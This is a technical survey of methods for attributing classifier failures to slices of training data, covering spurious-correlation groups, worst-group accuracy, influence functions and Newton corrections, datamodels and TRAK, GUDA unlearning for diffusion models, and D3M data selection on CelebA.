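# Attributing model failures to training subpopulations and spurious-correlation groups

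## What it means to trace a failure to a slice of training data

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "old" or "young" to a photograph of a face. It learns from a training set of labelled examples, and some of its mistakes come from that set. Researchers who study training-data attribution try to identify which training examples contributed to which outputs. Some of them try to connect failures on a recognisable kind of input to whole categories of training examples, such as one annotator's contributions or one class of images.

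*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example. The researchers trained an age classifier on images from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, selected so that age correlated with gender: 24,812 each of old men and young women, but only 6,203 each of old women and young men. Over five training runs, the classifier correctly classified 90.4% of the old men in the test set, but only 54.2% of the old women and 56.8% of the young men, where guessing would get about 50%. Accuracy over the whole test set was 79.5%, which doesn't show how poorly the classifier did on these two groups.

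The researchers had exaggerated an imbalance that already existed in CelebA. In the unaltered dataset, women make up 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the mistakes on old faces, so an old woman is nearly twice as likely as an old man to get the wrong label. As Jain and colleagues increased the imbalance from one-to-one to eight-to-one, accuracy on the rarer combinations fell, which is a good reason to suspect the data.

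### Slices, groups and worst-group accuracy

A slice, or subpopulation, is a set of examples that share a describable property. The photographs of old women used to test the model are a test slice, and the photographs of old men it learned from are a training slice. The training slice that causes a failure need not resemble the test slice where the failure appears. Here, the errors on old women may come from training photographs of old men and young women, which together make gender a good predictor of age.

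That link between gender and age is a spurious correlation: it connects an attribute with the label in the training data, but it is not what the task is about. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave the standard way of dividing up such data. They pair every value of the spurious attribute with every label, so that two genders and two ages yield four groups. Each is a spurious-correlation group. They then trained ordinary networks on three datasets of this kind, with these results on test data:

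| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | blond or dark hair | gender | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation words | 1,521 entailed pairs with negation, of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

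The same networks classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly on the training data, including the few blond men, so the failure appears only on examples they were not trained on.

The last column of the table holds worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. For a classifier $h$ and a set of groups $G$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(h)=\min_{g\in G}\;\Pr\left[h(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\right].$$

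For the age classifier, this is 54.2%, the lowest of the four group accuracies (the others are 56.8%, 90.4% and 91.5%). If the same groups appear in different proportions after deployment, overall accuracy becomes a differently weighted average of these four numbers, so it cannot fall below 54.2%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) likewise treats the measure as a guide to performance when the test population is skewed heavily towards the hardest group, and reports average accuracy alongside it.

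Worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, point out that any imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero if its mistakes are put in a group of their own. Low accuracy on a group is therefore interesting only if the group has a description other than "the inputs the classifier got wrong".

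### Estimating the effect of a set of training examples

Suppose a developer suspects a set $S$ of training examples. The direct check is to train again without $S$ and compare. Write $D$ for the full training set, $\theta(D)$ for the model that results from training on it, and $f$ for any number computed from a trained model, for instance its average loss on a test slice (loss is a penalty that shrinks as the model puts more probability on the right answer). Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, define the actual effect of removing $S$ as

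$$\Delta(S)=f\big(\theta(D\setminus S)\big)-f\big(\theta(D)\big).$$

If $f$ is the loss on old women, a negative $\Delta$ means that the classifier does better on them when trained without $S$. (Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.) The procedure is called leave-group-out retraining, and nearly everyone in the field treats its result as the ground truth. *GUDA* (2026) applies the same comparison to image generators, where $S$ might be all the pictures in one artistic style.

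Retraining once for every candidate slice soon becomes unaffordable, and attribution methods exist to avoid it. The oldest shortcut is the influence function, a first-order estimate of the effect of removing examples. It replaces deletion with a question from calculus: if the weight of these examples in training went down very slightly, how fast would $f$ change? The method then extends that slope in a straight line to full removal. With $N$ training examples, the estimate in the notation of Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, is

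$$\hat\Delta(S)=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla \ell_i .$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ describes how the loss on example $i$ changes with the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained model, and its inverse converts the examples' gradients into the change in parameters that would result from removing those examples. The gradient $\nabla f$ converts that change into a change in the quantity of interest.

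Since the formula is a sum over $S$, the estimated influence of a group is the sum of its members' estimated influences, and one pass over the data gives the estimate for any slice chosen later. But Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity comes from the approximation and not from the true effect. If a training set contains two copies of one photograph, deleting either has little effect because the other remains, but deleting both may change the model a good deal. Slices consist of similar examples almost by definition, which makes them a hard case for adding up influences. Koh and colleagues found that the sums tend to rank groups correctly but get the sizes of their effects wrong. The classical derivation also assumes that training ends at the single lowest point of the loss, an assumption that Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*,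 call unrealistic for deep networks.

A datamodel takes the opposite approach and does a great deal of retraining in advance. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train many models on random subsets of the training set, record each model's output on one test input $x$, and fit a simple function that predicts the output from a list of which examples were present. In its linear form the function is a sum of coefficients:

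$$g_x(D')=b+\sum_{i\in D'}\tau_i(x).$$

The coefficient $\tau_i(x)$ estimates how much including example $i$ raises the output on $x$. The constant $b$ is the same for every subset, so it cancels, and the predicted effect of removing a slice $S$ is $-\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i(x)$. Averaging this over the inputs in a test slice gives one number for each pair of training slice and test slice. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images. The fitted functions predicted average outputs on fresh random subsets with a correlation above 0.99. Removing a whole slice, such as every old man, is much less random, so the same correlation can't be assumed there, although Ilyas and colleagues report that predictions still correlate with outcomes on other kinds of subsets. Hardly anyone can train 300,000 models, but a later method, TRAK,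 estimates the same coefficients from randomly projected gradients, and Jain and colleagues use it with 100 models in D3M.

A datamodel describes how the outcome of a training procedure tends to change, across random seeds, when particular examples are included or left out. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes this from the effect an example had on one specific trained model. A developer with a faulty model may well want to know the effect on that model, but ordinary retraining can't show it because each run produces a new model.

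### Why look for a slice and not a list of examples

A ranking of 10,000 file names by estimated harm is of little use except for deciding which files to delete. A group such as "photographs of old men" is more useful because people can inspect it for labelling errors, compare it with the population the system will serve, and change it in the next round of data collection. Organisations also tend to manage data in groups already. Koh and colleagues mention experimental batches, demographic groups and the output of individual crowdworkers.

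Another reason is that the effect of removing a single image can be hard to distinguish from the noise of training. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested this by removing single images from tiny training sets, retraining, and measuring the effect on each test image. With 500 CIFAR-10 training images and random starting parameters, the p-value averaged 0.69 over 250,000 pairs of training and test images; a value under 0.05 is the usual sign of a real effect. Only a few pairs showed a stable effect, even though each training image was 0.2% of the data, a far larger share than in any realistic training set.

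Redundancy in the training data adds to the difficulty. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) note in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* that ImageNet, the standard large image collection, has more than 100 dog classes. They expected that removing one breed might have almost no effect, while removing all the dogs might change what the network learns. They removed whole classes because the effect would be easier to measure.

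Recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with four families of synthetic arithmetic, such as worked examples and bare facts. They scored every 512-token block of training text for its influence on held-out problems. Within one run, the scores predicted the results of retraining well over short stretches of training. Between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, rankings of the same blocks were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09), but the pattern across families replicated.

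Tracing a failure to a slice is less precise than tracing it to individual examples, because a described category includes harmless and useful examples along with the bad ones. In the D3M experiments, removing individually chosen images helped more than removing whole categories.

### Four claims of rising strength

"We traced the failure to this data" can mean quite different things, and the evidence required differs accordingly. It helps to separate four claims:

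1. The model fails on a coherent test slice.
2. A coherent training slice bears some statistical relation to the failure.
3. Removing that training slice and retraining reduces the failure.
4. Someone predicted the size of the reduction before retraining.

The first claim is easy to establish for the age classifier because it requires only a test set with gender labels. Evidence for the second might be a simple count showing that old men outnumber old women four to one, a large summed influence, or a series of negative datamodel coefficients. All of these can mislead because none involves training a model without the suspect data. An influence score is a prediction of what removing the data would do, and it carries the error from every approximation used to compute it.

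Removing a slice and retraining the model tests whether that data contributed to the failure, and research on biased tabular classifiers includes removal in a formal definition of a root cause. If retraining reduces the failure, the removed slice is not necessarily the only cause. In the face data, removing either old men or young women would weaken the link between gender and age, so either might help. If the failure persists, that is even weaker evidence that the slice was harmless, because a redundant slice may still cause the same failure.

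Some failures come from a shortage of training examples, so there is no slice to remove. In another experiment, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues removed 75% of the beaver pictures from the "aquatic mammals" class of a training set, which made beavers hard for the classifier. The remedy in this case is to add more beaver pictures.

Prediction in advance is the most demanding of the four, and papers often test a weaker version. Heo and colleagues, for instance, report the Spearman rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, which checks whether a method ranks groups correctly. A method can score perfectly on this measure and still predict a change of one percentage point when retraining produces a change of ten. A correct ranking is enough to choose which slice to investigate first, but deciding whether a removal is worthwhile also requires knowing the size of its effect.

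### What a fair retraining test needs

The starting parameters and the order of training examples depend on a random seed, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a training run as one draw from a distribution of models that the dataset determines. A run with a slice and a run without it would therefore differ somewhat even if the slice had no effect.

Variation between training runs affects small groups most. For the age classifier, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.2 percentage points for overall accuracy and 1.0 for old women, so a one-point gain on old women in a single run is little evidence of improvement. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) collects earlier findings that changing only the seed can greatly change fairness measures. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech model that differed only in seed. For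 Black speakers, the group on which the model performed worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the error bar computed from a single run. Error bars from resampling the test set do not include variation between seeds.

Each condition therefore needs at least several seeds, and pairing the runs helps. In *LoRIF* (2026), the full and reduced runs share their starting parameters and data order, and removing an example shrinks its batch from eight examples to seven but leaves later batches unchanged. Pairing probably helps less when a slice is a fifth of the training set, because nearly every batch changes. The spread across seeds is worth reporting along with the mean, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training examples whose removal changes how much models vary from run to run but barely changes the average.

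The comparison also needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random. Any deletion leaves less data, and often fewer training steps, so a comparison with the full-data model mixes the effect of removing the slice with the effect of training on less. Lee and colleagues give a good example of this control, although they studied the source of a skill rather than a failure. Starting from a partly trained model, they deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks from one family at a time and compared the result with a random deletion of the same size, matched for training steps, with three seeds for each condition. The model solved 0 of 200 held-out problems without the worked examples, 139 without the code traces, and 148 under random deletion. They considered the code-trace result close to random.

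Deleting an equal amount of random data is not always an adequate control. When Lee and colleagues deleted web text, the model solved 15 more problems than it did after random deletion. They treat this gain as confounded because the deletion also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57.1%. The same problem arises with spurious correlations. In the face data, random deletion leaves four times as many old men as old women, while deleting almost any set of old men improves the balance. Showing that particular images of old men cause the failure therefore requires a control that deletes random members of the majority groups. The D3M experiments include both this control and random deletion from the whole dataset.

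Finally, an evaluation should report overall accuracy as well as the gap between groups. A classifier that guessed at random would be equally accurate on old men and old women, so a narrower gap alone doesn't show improvement. Overall accuracy isn't enough either, because it can hide a loss in one group. When Jain, Lawrence and colleagues doubled the weight of old women and young men in training, accuracy on old women rose from 54.2% to 56.9% and overall accuracy rose from 79.5% to 79.7%, but accuracy on old men fell from 90.4% to 87.2%.

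## Crowdworkers and labelling rules as training groups

Many datasets are already grouped by source because they record who wrote each example or which program labelled it. When a model trained on such data fails, a developer can ask how it would behave without one source's contributions. In 2019, Koh and colleagues asked this about 380 crowdworkers and 28 labelling programs. They also asked whether summed influence functions could replace retraining the model without each group. There was good reason to doubt this, because removing everything one person contributed may be too large a change for a linear estimate.

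### Predictions for groups built to be difficult

Before turning to real contributors, they constructed groups of their own in five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
| Enron | spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3,289 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | image of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
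| MNIST | handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | does a chemical cause a disease? | 24,177 | 328 | 67.4% |

The model was always logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability. Training has a single best solution, so two runs on the same data produce practically the same model. Retraining therefore doesn't introduce the differences between random seeds seen in neural networks, and any gap between prediction and outcome is an error in the prediction.

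Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups per dataset (slightly fewer for MNIST), each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They formed 500 of the groups in five ways: from examples with similar values of one feature, clusters of similar inputs, clusters of similar gradients, random members of one class, and random members of the whole dataset. The other 1,200 were meant to stress-test the approximation. For each of six test examples, including the three with the highest loss, the researchers formed groups of training examples whose estimated influences on that test example were all strongly positive or all strongly negative. They then retrained the model once for each group, leaving that group out.

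The Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, which surprised the researchers. However, the predicted sizes were often badly wrong, usually with the right sign but too small.

The correlations may be a little higher than they would be in practice. Group sizes varied a hundredfold, and deleting a large group tends to have a larger effect than deleting a small one, so some of the agreement could come from size alone. A developer comparing two groups of similar size can't assume a correlation of 0.9.

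However, predictions were not reliably too small for groups with a negative influence on test loss, meaning groups whose removal should lower the loss. These are the harmful groups that a developer investigating a failure hopes to find, and the predicted improvement from removing them can be larger than the real one.

The influence function approximates the loss on a test example with a straight line that touches the loss curve at the current model. Because the curve bends upwards, the line lies below it everywhere else, so the influence function overestimates decreases in loss and underestimates increases. As a partial remedy, Koh and colleagues suggest using influence only to estimate the new parameters, then computing the test loss at those parameters directly. This takes more computation, because the developer can no longer just add up stored scores.

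### Labelling rules: coverage and class balance

The chemical-disease dataset, CDR, has natural groups because programs labelled its training sentences. In an earlier project, people explained in ordinary language why they classified certain sentences as they did, and a parser turned their explanations into labelling functions. Each function either labels a sentence or abstains. Koh and colleagues used 28 of these functions and grouped the sentences that each one labelled. If several functions labelled the same sentence, the researchers included one copy of it per function and divided its weight equally among the copies.

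The functions' ranking by influence almost perfectly matched their ranking by actual effect on overall test loss, with a reported Spearman correlation of 1. Influence was strongly associated with coverage (the share of sentences a function labels) but not with precision (the share of its labels that are correct). The same held when the researchers compared positive functions only with other positive functions.

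A rule's accuracy matters so little partly because each rule in this dataset can output only one of the two labels. Deleting a positive rule with high coverage removes many positive examples and shifts the balance between the classes, so the retrained model does worse on positive test sentences and better on negative ones. If a developer traces a failure on positive sentences to the negative rule with the highest coverage, that rule may still be good. The model may have seen too many negative examples, in which case deleting the same number of other negative examples would help about as much.

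Koh and colleagues present the link with coverage as an association, not a causal finding. When they retrained without a function's examples, they also kept the 328 features they had chosen using the full dataset. A complete rerun would have repeated the feature selection.

### Crowdworkers: different effects on different genres

The other natural groups come from MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are a spurious cue for contradiction. Crowdworkers received a sentence and wrote follow-on sentences that agreed with it, contradicted it or were neutral. The training set has 392,702 examples from 380 workers and covers five genres of text. Koh and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors and trained logistic regression on the pairs. They then retrained it once for each worker, leaving out that worker's examples.

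The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86 across genres. This was lower than for the constructed groups, but the predictions were still useful for deciding which workers' examples to inspect. The number of examples a worker had written didn't predict their influence, unlike with labelling functions, where larger groups had more influence.

The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the training set, and had a large negative influence. Koh and colleagues retrained without these examples, but their paper gives conflicting accounts of the effect. In the main text, they write that removing the examples made overall test performance worse. Under their definition, however, a negative influence on test loss predicts that removal will improve performance. They also write in the appendix that this worker lowered performance on many genres, which fits the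 definition. The main text may contain a slip, but the direction of the result remains uncertain.

The breakdown by genre is more informative. The genres fell into two blocks, one with fiction, face-to-face conversation and a report on the September 11 attacks, and the other with travel guides, government documents, letters and two other genres. If a worker's examples helped on one block, they tended to hurt on the other. The prolific worker's examples helped on fiction and hurt on many other genres, even though the worker contributed about equally to each genre in the training set. So the same training slice can cause failures on one test slice and prevent them on another.

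Koh and colleagues didn't establish what distinguished the workers' sentences. Their model was also weak. It classified 50.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels and 64.7% for a neural network on the same data. A stronger model might use the workers' examples quite differently.

### Why influences add up and effects do not

Influence functions can underestimate the effect of deleting a group even when the model is just the average of a list of numbers. If 25 of 100 numbers each lie 4 below the average, deleting them raises the average by 25 × 4 / 75, or 1.33. The influence function predicts a rise of 25 × 4 / 100, or 1, because it still divides by 100 although only 75 numbers remain.

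In a model with many parameters, the curvature matrix $H$ does the job of that 100. Every training example pulls on the parameters through its gradient, and it also adds curvature, which makes the parameters harder to move. The influence function removes a group's gradients and leaves its curvature behind. The one-step Newton approximation removes both. Let $H_S$ be the part of $H$ that comes from the examples in $S$:

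$$H_S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla^2\ell_i .$$

For a quantity $f$ that is linear in the parameters, such as the score of a test example in logistic regression, the Newton estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{Nt}}(S)=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top}\,(H-H_S)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i .$$

This formula differs from the influence formula only in using $H-H_S$ instead of $H$. It is not additive, because the matrix depends on which examples are removed.

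The Newton estimate is exact for squared-error losses, so it would be exact for the average above. For logistic regression it is an approximation, but Koh and colleagues found it very close to the results of retraining on most datasets, with somewhat larger errors on Diabetes. Most of the error in influence functions therefore came from ignoring the change in curvature.

The formula becomes very simple when a group consists of $m$ identical copies of one example $x$ and $f$ is again a test score:

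$$\Delta(S)\approx\frac{\hat\Delta(S)}{1-m\,c},\qquad c=\frac{1}{N}\,p(1-p)\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x .$$

Here $p$ is the model's predicted probability for the example, and $c$ is each copy's curvature-weighted leverage, which is large when the model's prediction is uncertain and few other training examples resemble this one. The product $mc$ is the share of the curvature in the direction of $x$ that comes from the copies, and it is always below 1. For the average, $c$ is 1/100 and $m$ is 25, so the true effect is the influence divided by 0.75.

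### A reversed ranking and a reversed sign

If $mc$ were the same for every group, underestimation would do no harm to the ranking. Every prediction would be too small by the same factor. But the factor varies. Suppose a developer compares two groups of ten identical examples:

| Group | Summed influence | Copies $m$ | Leverage $c$ | Estimated actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.0 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.0 |
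| B | 1.5 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.5 / (1 − 0.1) = 1.67 |

Influence ranks B above A, but retraining would reverse the order. The copies in A supply half the curvature in their direction, so removing them leaves the model much less constrained there, while the copies in B supply only a tenth of the curvature in theirs. The risk of misranking is greatest for a group of similar examples that nothing else in the training set resembles, which describes many rare slices.

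Koh and colleagues built a small dataset to show this effect. It contains many copies of four distinct points, with two points of opposite classes on each of two perpendicular axes. They could set the leverage on each axis separately by changing the points' distances from the origin. When they plotted influence against the Newton estimate, the groups fell on two separate lines, and a group with low influence could have a large effect.

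The error can be worse for groups of different examples, where the influence estimate may have the wrong sign. Removing such a group reduces the curvature more in some directions than in others. The Newton step then points in a different direction from the influence step, so one step can raise a test example's score while the other lowers it. To produce such cases, they drew 120 training points in 60 dimensions from two overlapping clouds, examined every pair of points, and kept the 120 pairs for which the two steps differed most in direction. They then solved for a test point on which the two estimates would be nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs.

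They chose both the groups and the test point to make the influence estimate fail, and they compared it with the Newton estimate, not with retrained models. The example proves that high correlation isn't guaranteed, but not that sign reversals are common. Their theory allows much more scatter than they saw in the five real datasets. A stronger penalty on large weights narrows the possible gap between the two estimates, and the correlations did rise when they increased it, but the penalties in the main experiments were too weak to explain the good results. They left open why the correlations were so high on real data.

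### The price of the Newton correction

The Newton estimate requires a new matrix inverse for every candidate group, while influence functions require only one for all of them. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a compromise that applies the Newton correction to each example separately and then adds up the results. In logistic regression, the correction divides each example's influence by $1-c$. The resulting scores are additive, like those from ordinary influence functions, and require hardly any more computation.

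On five image, text and audio datasets, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, including clusters of similar ones. The rescaled sums were close to the actual effects in nearly every case, while ordinary influence usually underestimated them. The advantage was largest when the model had at least about as many parameters as training examples. With many more examples than parameters, a single example contributes little curvature, so the two methods agree.

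However, the compromise still ranks A and B in the wrong order. Dividing by $1-c$ raises A from 1.0 to 1.05 and B from 1.5 to 1.52, so B still comes first. The correction accounts for the curvature that each example supplies alone, but not for the curvature that ten copies supply together. The correction's accuracy guarantee assumes that the gradients and curvature of different examples overlap very little, and identical copies violate this completely. The results on clusters suggest that many realistic groups are varied enough for the method to work, at least up to 5% of the data. For near-duplicates, the full Newton step is safer.

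*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) finds that when $k$ of $n$ training examples are removed at random from a model with $d$ parameters, the error in the Newton step's parameter estimates grows like $kd/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. With ten times as much data, deleting the same number of examples therefore produces about a hundredth of the error. The examples in a slice are not chosen at random, so this result is optimistic for slice deletions.

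### Adding interactions between examples

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning* points out that the good results for groups come from models with convex losses, which deep learning does not have. A neural network has no single best solution, and its curvature matrix is too large to invert exactly. In May 2026, Heo and colleagues tested how well group influence works under these conditions and proposed a correction.

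They keep the influence function's estimate of how the parameters move, and improve its estimate of how $f$ responds by including the curvature of $f$, written $H_f$. If $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ is the parameter shift associated with example $i$, and $u_S$ is the sum of these shifts over the group, their estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{int}}(S)=\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S .$$

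The first term is the ordinary summed influence. The second expands into a sum of contributions $u_i^{\top}H_f u_j$, one for every pair of examples in the group. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues show that the contribution tends to be positive when two similar examples have the same label and negative when their labels differ. The positive contributions account for the redundancy of near-duplicates, which a plain sum ignores.

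This correction accounts for the curvature of the test loss, which also makes influence overstate the effect of harmful groups. Unlike the Newton step, it does not replace $H$ with $H-H_S$. When $f$ is a test score in logistic regression, $H_f$ is zero and the new term vanishes, so groups A and B would keep their misleading scores of 1.0 and 1.5.

The experiments covered six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on MNIST to a small image network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10. For each combination, the researchers formed 50 groups by picking a random training example and adding the examples whose model outputs were most similar to its own. Each group had 400 examples, except in one small dataset, where each had 100. The researchers then retrained the model from scratch without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

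Ordinary group influence had a strong rank correlation with the outcome on MNIST but almost none on the harder combinations. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations, with gains of up to 0.67. TRAK, with its scores summed over each group, did about as well as ordinary influence. The researchers also tried adding an earlier correction, which expands the parameter shift to second order, to their own estimate. This made little difference in some cases and substantially reduced the correlation in others. Gopher, a tool for explaining bias in classifiers of tabular records, also uses second-order influence.

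The near-zero correlations are far below the 0.89 to 0.99 that Koh and colleagues found. Non-convex training and the approximations needed to invert $H$ are probably two of the causes. Unlike Koh and colleagues, Heo and colleagues also used groups of equal size, so a method could not exploit easy differences in size. They don't report retraining with several seeds for each group. Removing 400 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images may change the test loss by little more than changing the seed would, which would limit the correlation any method could achieve.

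A separate experiment tested the same idea on adding data. It used influence scores to choose 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool, for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B on each of seven tasks. The average score was 57.3 with examples chosen by ordinary influence, 63.0 with random examples and 66.9 with the interaction term. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary influence scored 19.4 and random choice 46.8. In smaller tests, where the selections were easy to inspect, the examples chosen by ordinary influence came from only a few classes. The interaction term prevents this by lowering the score of candidates that resemble examples already chosen, and it added less than a minute of computation per task.

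On GSM8K, choosing examples by the similarity of their text representations scored 58.4, higher than the interaction term's 52.7.

### Unlearning a group instead of summing over it

*GUDA*, from January 2026, estimates which group of training images contributed most to a picture generated by a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. It does this without summation. For each group, it starts from the fully trained model and creates an approximate "model without the group" through unlearning, a short round of further training intended to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

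To unlearn a CIFAR-10 class, the procedure adds noise to a picture from that class and trains the model to restore it to something like the nearest pictures from the other classes. A second training objective keeps the model's behaviour on those other classes close to the original. The class's score for a generated image is the difference between the full and unlearned models on a standard lower bound on the image's log-likelihood.

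The researchers also retrained the model from scratch ten times, leaving out a different class each time, to see which class retraining would rank first. The full model skipped a random class in every epoch so it received no more updates than the others. The table shows how often each method ranked the same class first as retraining did for 2,048 generated images. DAS and D-TRAK score individual training images for diffusion models, and CLIP similarity measures how much the generated image looks like each class.

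| Method | Same top class as retraining | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 h 2 min |
| DAS, averaged over each class | 71.6% | 35 h 24 min |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | under 1 min |
| D-TRAK, summed | 60.9% | 30 h 30 min |
| TRAK, summed | 11.8% | 30 h 58 min |
| Retraining | – | 207 h 47 min |

The strongest result is that unlearning was about 100 times faster than retraining. The gain in accuracy is less convincing, because GUDA beat DAS by only about 23 images out of 2,048, even though DAS just averages scores for individual images. A good additive method can evidently find the main class despite non-additivity when the classes are as distinct as cars and horses. TRAK's 11.8% is close to the 10% expected from guessing, but this may be due more to applying TRAK to image generators than to summing scores.

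Agreement on the complete ranking of classes was poor, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.265 for GUDA and 0.267 for DAS. The lower ranks may be mostly noise, since removing either frogs or deer from the training data probably makes little difference to a picture of a car. The researchers trained only one comparison model per class, so it isn't known how well two rounds of retraining would agree with each other.

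A harder test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, fine-tuned on pictures in 60 artistic styles. On 320 generated images covering 16 of the styles, *GUDA*'s top-ranked style matched the one from retraining 45.6% of the time, against 33.8% for CLIP similarity. The correlation between *GUDA*'s full ranking and the one from retraining was 0.239. The speed advantage over retraining shrank to about five times, because retraining here meant repeating only the fine-tuning. Each retrained model could therefore still have learned something about its excluded style from Stable Diffusion's original training.

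The results also depend on the unlearning procedure. Agreement on CIFAR-10 fell from 72.7% to 61.9% with a different procedure, and there is no formal bound on how far an unlearned model may be from a retrained one. A developer must also choose the groups in advance and run a round of unlearning for each. That is reasonable for ten classes, but MultiNLI's 380 crowdworkers would require 380 rounds, whereas influence functions need only one pass over the data.

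## Removing the CelebA images behind worst-group errors

Crowdworkers, labelling programs and artistic styles are groups that exist before anyone investigates a failure. A developer who knows only that an age classifier does badly on old women has no such groups to check. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), which starts from individual training images instead. D3M estimates how each image affects the groups that the classifier handles worst, deletes the harmful images and retrains the classifier. The researchers then looked up which describable slices of the data had the worst scores, and retrained without five of those slices. Comparing the two results gives some idea of how much worse it is to delete named slices than individually chosen images.

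D3M needs group labels such as "old woman" only for a small validation set, so nobody has to label the gender of the people in the training images.

### How TRAK scores a training image

D3M measures how well the classifier does on a validation image $z$ by its margin,

$$f(z)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. With two labels, the margin is positive when the classifier favours the right one, and it reflects small changes in confidence that accuracy would miss. A linear datamodel treats the margin as a sum of coefficients $\tau_i(z)$, one for each image in the training set. TRAK estimates these coefficients from gradients:

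1. Train a model.
2. Draw a random matrix $P$. A gradient has one entry for each of the model's millions of parameters, and multiplying by $P$ compresses it to a much shorter list.
3. For every training and validation image, compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters, and compress it to $g(z)=P^{\top}\nabla f(z)$.
4. For each pair of a validation image $z$ and a training image $z_i$, compute

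$$\tau_i(z)=g(z)^{\top}\Big(\sum_j g(z_j)\,g(z_j)^{\top}\Big)^{-1} g(z_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right label of $z_i$.

5. Repeat with newly trained models and average the coefficients.

(In the main text of the paper, the last factor in step 4 refers to the validation image. This looks like a slip, since the appendix applies it to the training images.)

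The formula has the same structure as an influence function, with a matrix inverse between two gradients. The coefficient is positive if fitting the training image raises the margin on $z$, and negative if fitting the image lowers the margin. The matrix inverse reduces the coefficient when many other training images pull the parameters in the same direction. The factor $1-p_i$ is close to zero for images the model classifies correctly with high confidence and close to one for images it gets wrong, so mislabelled training images can have unusually large coefficients.

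Jain and colleagues averaged over 100 models, each trained on half of the training images, and computed one gradient per image for each model. This takes much more computation than training one classifier, but far less than training the 300,000 models behind the original datamodels.

### Turning coefficients into deletions

For each training image, D3M averages the coefficients over the validation images in each group $g$, which gives $\tau_i(g)$. It then combines the groups into a single group alignment score:

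$$A_i=\frac{\sum_{g}\exp(\beta\,\ell_g)\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_{g'}\exp(\beta\,\ell_{g'})}.$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the ordinarily trained classifier's average loss on group $g$. Groups with a higher loss receive more weight, and the constant $\beta$ controls how much more. At $\beta=0$ all groups count equally, and with a very large $\beta$ only the worst group counts. Jain and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 without tuning it. They didn't use the worst group alone, because a classifier may do badly on several groups, as the age classifier does on both old women and young men.

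Suppose there are two groups, with average losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Since $e^{0.2}\approx 1.22$ and $e^{1.2}\approx 3.32$, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If a training image has a coefficient of +0.4 for the group with the low loss and −0.3 for the group with the high loss, its score is

$$0.27\times 0.4+0.73\times(-0.3)\approx -0.11.$$

D3M deletes this image, even though it helps one group more than it hurts the other. With equal weights, the score would have been +0.05 and D3M would have kept the image.

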